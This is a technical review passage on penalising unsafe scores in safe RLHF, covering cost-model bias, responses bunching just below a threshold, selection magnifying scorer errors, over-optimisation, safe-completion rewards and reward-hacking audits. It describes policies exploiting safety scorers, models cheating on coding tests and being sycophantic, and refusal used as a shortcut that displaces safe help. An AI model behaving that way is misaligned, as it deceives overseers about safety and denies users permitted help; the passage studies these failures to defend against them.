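Pandit and colleagues worry that cost models trained on comparisons score safe responses too high. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) worry that these models underestimate costs, mainly in robotics. A robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit more, so a few runs have enormous costs. Comparisons show that these runs are worse than others but not how much worse, so the cost model underestimates the average cost. A policy can then meet the estimated limit while breaking the real one. Both errors could occur in the same model, and a constant shift can't fix both because one affects mild cases near the dividing line and the other affects extreme cases.

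Li and colleagues change the label term of the cost model's loss. For an unsafe example, they replace $-\log\sigma(C)$ with

$$-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$$

The region from zero to $\delta$ is called a dead zone. Under the standard loss, the upward push on an unsafe example's cost is weak once that cost is well above zero. At a cost of 2, the push is 0.12. A dead zone of 1 raises it to 0.27, so unsafe examples end up with higher costs.

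They also adjust $\delta$ during training, using a small batch of new runs labelled by people. Each adjustment brings the share of runs with estimated costs above zero closer to the share labelled unsafe. Like Han's map, this uses new labels to correct the scorer's level.

The table shows the true average costs on three simulated navigation tasks. The last column shows results when the training algorithm had access to the true costs.

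| Task | Limit | Ordinary cost model | Li and colleagues' method | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The ordinary cost model led to violations on all three tasks, and the new method removed them. Rewards fell slightly on Goal and Button and by about a fifth on Push. The improvement can't be attributed to the dead zone alone, because the method also includes a loss term that spreads the scores out. Without the labels collected during policy training, average costs were 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit.

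Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the estimated costs a heavier upper tail, but only in the sense that more of the distribution lies above every positive value, which would also be true if all the costs rose. They compared their method with a simpler remedy, training the ordinary model against stricter limits of 18, 15 and 10 on the Goal task. This reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance between cost and reward than their method did. They also point out that when people supply only preferences and labels, the true limit isn't available as a number, so it can't be lowered.

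For a hinge on a 0-to-1 score, a dead zone would act partly as a hidden change of threshold. If we ignore the ranking term, responses that annotators label unsafe with probability $q$ have zero cost at $q=0.5$ under the standard loss, and at $q\approx 0.41$ with a dead zone of 1. A threshold at zero cost would therefore start penalising responses with a 41% chance of being unsafe. The developer may want that, but the score is no longer a calibrated probability, and a developer who then lowers the threshold as a precaution has corrected for the same risk twice.

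The evidence from language models is thin. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on Safe RLHF data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their method had a win rate of 82.1% on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and the two were nearly equal on helpfulness. The two policies had almost the same average cost, −3.03 and −2.97, so the improvement in the judge's ratings barely showed in the scores from the cost model used for evaluation.

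## How a trained model can satisfy the penalty and still be unsafe

A scorer that is accurate before training can measure safety poorly once training optimises against it. The penalty depends only on unsafe scores, and a policy can lower its scores without becoming much safer, or become safer only by refusing to help.

### Responses just below the threshold

Lowering an unsafe score that is already under $\tau$ does not reduce the hinge penalty, but the helpfulness reward often keeps rising as an answer becomes more detailed and therefore riskier. The policy then does best with answers that score just below $\tau$.

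Suppose a prompt has five possible answers with unsafe scores of 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. The reference model gives each one 20% of the time. Each answer is more detailed than the one before, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the best policy at $\beta=1$. The last penalty in the table smooths the hinge's corner with a rescaled softplus, $\tfrac{\lambda}{10}\log(1+e^{10(u-\tau)})$.

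| Penalty | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Average score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 64% | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| Hinge, $\tau=0.5$, $\lambda=10$ | 6% | 16% | 43% | 26% | 10% | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| Hinge, $\tau=0.5$, $\lambda=30$ | 9% | 24% | 65% | 2% | 0% | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| Hinge, $\tau=0.3$, $\lambda=30$ | 26% | 72% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Softplus, $\tau=0.5$, $\lambda=30$ | 19% | 43% | 36% | 2% | 0% | 0.29 | 1.2 |

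With a penalty weight of 30 and a threshold of 0.5, only 2% of responses exceed the threshold. But if the scores are calibrated probabilities, 37% of responses are still unsafe, because nearly two thirds of all responses score 0.45.

One remedy is to add a safety margin by setting the threshold below the highest risk the developer would accept. Lowering it to 0.3 cuts the average risk to 20%, but the responses now collect at 0.25. Another remedy is the softplus penalty, which starts to discourage responses before they reach the threshold and so spreads them out more. Both remedies reduce the average reward.

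No published study seems to have measured this bunching. The nearest evidence comes from Han, whose budgets apply to average harm. Under the loosest budget, 0.20, the penalty switched off, which confirms that the pressure disappears once a policy complies. But the scorer's average settled at 0.15, not close to the limit, so this result doesn't show bunching. The average was presumably lower because Han's basic reward also discourages harm. A direct test would compare the distribution of scores before and after training, and have people label the responses that score just below $\tau$.

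### How selection magnifies small errors

Bunching can happen even with a perfect scorer. An imperfect one creates another problem, because training favours harmful responses that the scorer wrongly passes.

Suppose 99% of the reference model's responses to a dangerous prompt are safe, and the scorer correctly gives them 0.1. The other 1% are harmful and should get 0.9, but the scorer gives them 0.1 as well. The scorer's average error is $0.01\times0.8=0.008$, which would look excellent in most tests. With a threshold of 0.5, none of these responses incurs a penalty, so if the harmful ones have a reward 3 higher than the safe ones, training multiplies their odds by $e^{3/\beta}$.

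| Policy | Harmful responses | Average scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.008 |
| Trained, $\beta=2$ | 4% | 0.03 |
| Trained, $\beta=1$ | 17% | 0.13 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.5$ | 80% | 0.64 |

The scorer is the same in every row, and the average penalty is always zero. The average error grows because the policy more often gives the responses that the scorer gets wrong.

Choosing among sampled responses has a similar effect without any training. With the same reference model, the chance that at least one sample is a missed harmful response is about 10% for 10 samples and 63% for 100. Pandit and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far selection by estimated scores can diverge from selection by true scores, which also grows with the number of samples. In practice, using ten samples seems to have done little damage. For each of 80 prompts, Pandit and colleagues chose the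 response with the highest reward minus hinge penalty, and a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe. The same procedure with Safe RLHF produced 49 safe responses.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a problem of compression. A scorer reduces many human concerns to one number, so good and bad responses can get the same score. Optimisation then moves towards the bad ones whenever they are easier to produce or earn more reward. The survey also cites evidence that models which learn such shortcuts can go on to game oversight more generally.

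### Measured over-optimisation

The classic measurements concern learned rewards rather than unsafe scores. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled the preferences used to train a smaller proxy reward model, and a policy then optimised the proxy (setup as described in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). The proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward rises only at first and then often falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem.

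According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rises like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling an early gain therefore requires about four times the KL divergence, and the reward eventually falls. Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent it.

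A hinge should cause less over-optimisation of the unsafe score than an objective that always rewards lower scores. A linear penalty rewards strange responses with extremely low scores, whereas a hinge treats them the same as an ordinary response at the threshold. However, a hinge allows responses to bunch at the threshold. It also does not limit over-optimisation of the helpfulness reward, which can still favour harmful responses that the scorer misses.

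Evidence that policies exploit safety scorers is fairly weak. In one of Han's runs with corrected scores, a language model labelled every training response. From step 20 onwards, the scorer's averages stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates, and harm in the last 20 steps was 3.2%, within the 10% budget. There was no visible sign that the policy had learned to exploit the scorer. But this was a mild test, because Han's runs lasted only 80 steps and changed the policy very little, with KL divergences of roughly 0.02 to 0.05.

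Pandit and colleagues had people check the responses that their cost model passed. The cost model passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the policy they had trained against it, and people judged 56 of those unsafe (6.2%). It passed 786 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, and people judged 72 of those unsafe (9.2%). If training had mainly taught the first policy to exploit the cost model, that policy should have had the higher rate. However, people didn't check the responses that the cost model rejected, so the share of all unsafe responses that it missed is unknown.

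In the Alpaca results from Peng and colleagues, the cost model was more lenient than GPT-4 both before and after training, but the figures can't settle whether training exploited it. The share of responses rated safe was 20 percentage points higher under the cost model than under GPT-4 before training, and 39 points higher after Safe RLHF. The wider gap could be a sign of exploitation, but the gap can also grow because more responses pass the cost model. By GPT-4's standard, at least 46% of the responses that the cost model passed were unsafe before training, and at least 43% were afterwards.

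### Refusal as a shortcut

Nearly every scorer rates a refusal as safe, so refusing is an easy way to avoid the penalty. How much reward the policy loses by refusing depends on how the reward function treats refusals. Han's basic reward for harmful prompts has no helpfulness term, so a refusal scores as high as the most useful safe answer.

Han's results fit this. As the budget tightened, refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.9% to 53.9%, while harmful responses fell by between five and six percentage points. The judge labelled every response as a refusal, a safe answer or harmful, so the share of safe answers must have fallen by about 7 points. Some of the new refusals therefore replaced answers that were already safe. *Every Sample Counts* similarly reports that, in an experiment with Llama 2 7B, a method it calls Safe-DPO made responses more harmless but severely reduced the model's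 ability to follow instructions.

Refusal training can also leave a model unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which learned when to refuse largely from the intent a prompt suggests. When asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics in two ways, o3 refused the more suspicious wording and fully answered the neutral one. A model trained this way can therefore score well on obviously harmful requests and still give dangerous information to someone who words the request neutrally.

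One remedy is to limit refusals of legitimate requests, as Han does with a second budget. The experiments hardly tested this budget, because the policies refused at most 5% of benign prompts when the limit was 10%, and with corrected scores the refusal multiplier stayed at or near zero. Such a limit also does not affect harmful prompts, where a bare refusal may be safe but less useful than an explanation or a safer alternative.

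### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to reward such alternatives directly. Yuan and colleagues used it for GPT-5. The reward for a response is

$$r = h\cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation) to 1 (full compliance with OpenAI's content policy), and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by offering well-explained, constructive alternatives. A bare refusal might have $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with useful safe advice might earn 0.6. A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is.

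The product is still a trade-off, not a strict limit. A mildly unsafe response with $s=0.7$ and $h=0.9$ earns 0.63, slightly more than the safe advice. Every fully compliant response also has $s=1$, so the reward has a flat region like the one below a hinge's threshold. Within that region, training favours the most helpful responses the policy allows, so responses may still gather at its edge. This is partly intended, but it makes the position of the edge important.

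Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five outside reviewers compared the two models' responses without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

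This is good evidence that a model can refuse less bluntly without becoming less safe. The automatic ratings are harder to interpret. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a 1-to-4 scale, but that scale gives a hard refusal the lowest score by definition. The automatic grader also rated slightly more responses to malicious requests about illicit behaviour as unsafe, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were mostly less severe. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the supervised training before reinforcement learning changed too. Nobody seems to have compared this reward with a hinge penalty.

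*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe explanations and alternatives. Its own approach keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive.

### Developers' choices

A developer can also improve a reported safety rate by raising the threshold, without changing the policy. In the five-answer example with a weight of 10, 36% of responses score above 0.5 but only 10% score above 0.7, so using the higher threshold cuts the reported unsafe rate by more than two thirds. This can happen without any intent to mislead, for example if the developer tries several thresholds and keeps the one whose results look most sensible.

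Using the same scorer to train and evaluate a policy is a subtler problem, because any harmful response the scorer misses adds nothing to either the penalty or the reported harm rate. An evaluator from the same family has a weaker form of this problem, because it probably shares training data and labelling rules with the original scorer. The next table shows how several studies checked their results.

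| Study | Safety signal in training | Main evaluator | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF labels | Cost model from PKU-Alignment | Language-model judge, one of two models |
| Kim and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF labels | Cost model | Five annotators |
| Peng and colleagues | Cost model | Same cost model | GPT-4 |
| Pandit and colleagues, penalty weights | Own cost model | Same cost model | None |
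| Pandit and colleagues, cost models and objectives | Two cost models | People | WildGuard |
| Han | Jev or an open model | Separate language model | Judge that sees images, one annotator |
| Yuan and colleagues | Models applying OpenAI's policy | Model applying the same policy | Outside reviewers |

This affects the evidence on penalty strength most. Nguyen and colleagues tested all eight penalty sizes on the smaller of their two models, for which they report only cost-model ratings. Pandit and colleagues found that a fixed weight of 30 brought every response's score under 0.5, but the scores came from the same cost model that the policy had trained against. Their result shows that the policy learned to satisfy the penalty, but it can't show that every response was safe.

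The benefit looks smaller in human comparisons than in the cost model's ratings. On 120 jailbreak prompts, Pandit and colleagues' cost model rated 106 responses from their main policy safe, compared with 22 from Safe RLHF. On a broader set of 1,172 prompts, people found the main policy's response more harmless in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. Against SACPO, the split was 554 to 509, a difference that could easily be chance. The two evaluations used different prompts and questions, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the cost model's bias, but the human comparisons are the better guide to how the policies differ.

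An outside judge can also miss harmful responses. Han's main judge agreed closely with a human annotator on 200 responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it found only 72% of the responses that the annotator considered harmful. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no safety protocol that developers apply consistently. Developers use different judges, kinds of attack and numbers of attempts, so harm rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

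### Staying close and allowing for uncertainty

The standard defence is the KL term, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In the example of magnified errors, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 cut the harmful share from 80% to 4%. But the KL term limits all change, including improvements, and it does not protect against errors on responses the reference model already gives often.

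Allowing for the scorer's uncertainty is more selective. A developer can train several scorers and replace the unsafe score with their average $\bar u$ plus a multiple $k$ of their standard deviation $s_u$:

$$\lambda\max(0,\;\bar u + k s_u - \tau)$$

If five scorers give a response 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.31. With $k=1$, the adjusted score is 0.59, so a threshold of 0.5 now penalises the response. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) takes a related approach, training the policy against an adversarially chosen reward model.

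Methods that rely on agreement between scorers fail when all the scorers make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data. These methods may also encourage over-refusal, because scorers tend to agree about refusals and disagree about detailed answers on sensitive topics.

### Auditing rewards and refreshing the scorer

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to detect exploitation during training. They first train a model to find responses that exploit a fixed reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise such responses from the reward model's internal activations. During ordinary training, they multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine.

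They tested this on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), excessive length and cheating on coding tests. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
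| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Every defence helped, but the KL penalty and the averaged reward models lost much of the gain in helpfulness, while the Auditor kept nearly all of it. Retraining the reward model used exploits from the same search, so the last two rows suggest that the Auditor's benefit comes from more than the extra data.

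None of these tests involves an unsafe score, and the method would need changes before it could protect a hinge term. Multiplying a penalty by a low probability would shrink it, so a suspicious response would be penalised less. The same happens with any negative reward, so a suspicious response with a reward of −2 would move up towards zero. A safer design would subtract a fixed amount for suspected exploitation, or raise the unsafe score itself. The Auditor also stays fixed while the policy trains, so a long enough run might exploit it too, though Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor's adversarial training makes this unlikely.

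Refreshing the scorer means labelling the policy's latest responses and retraining on them. The retrained reward model in the table was updated in a similar way, but its new data came from a model searching for exploits, and the policy's own responses may contain different ones. Li and colleagues' robot experiments are a more direct test. Their policies met the cost limits on the Goal and Push tasks only when training used newly collected labels.

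### Knowing when to stop

Another defence is to stop raising a score once it no longer tracks what it is meant to measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an early version by Moskovitz and colleagues from 2023. A developer first trains policies to maximise the reward model's score, then compares their scores with a trusted evaluation to find the score at which quality peaks. The developer then runs constrained training with that score as the target, while keeping the policy close to the starting model.

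A hinge stops pushing the unsafe score down once it reaches $\tau$, so $\tau$ could be set where lower scores stop corresponding to safer responses. Finding that point takes trusted labels, and the point may move as the policy changes. The hinge doesn't limit the helpfulness reward, which would need its own stopping point.

*InfoRM* (2024) proposes an indicator, computed from the reward model's internal representation, that detects over-optimisation. A developer could use it to decide when to collect new labels, without running a trusted evaluation at every step.

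All of these defences eventually depend on labels that the training process hasn't influenced. Human checks are most useful on responses that the scorer passed, especially those with high rewards or scores just below $\tau$, because bunching and selection both concentrate failures there. Estimating how common the failures are still requires a random sample of the passed responses. For Pandit and colleagues' policy, where 56 of 898 passed responses were unsafe, a random sample of 50 would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one unsafe response.
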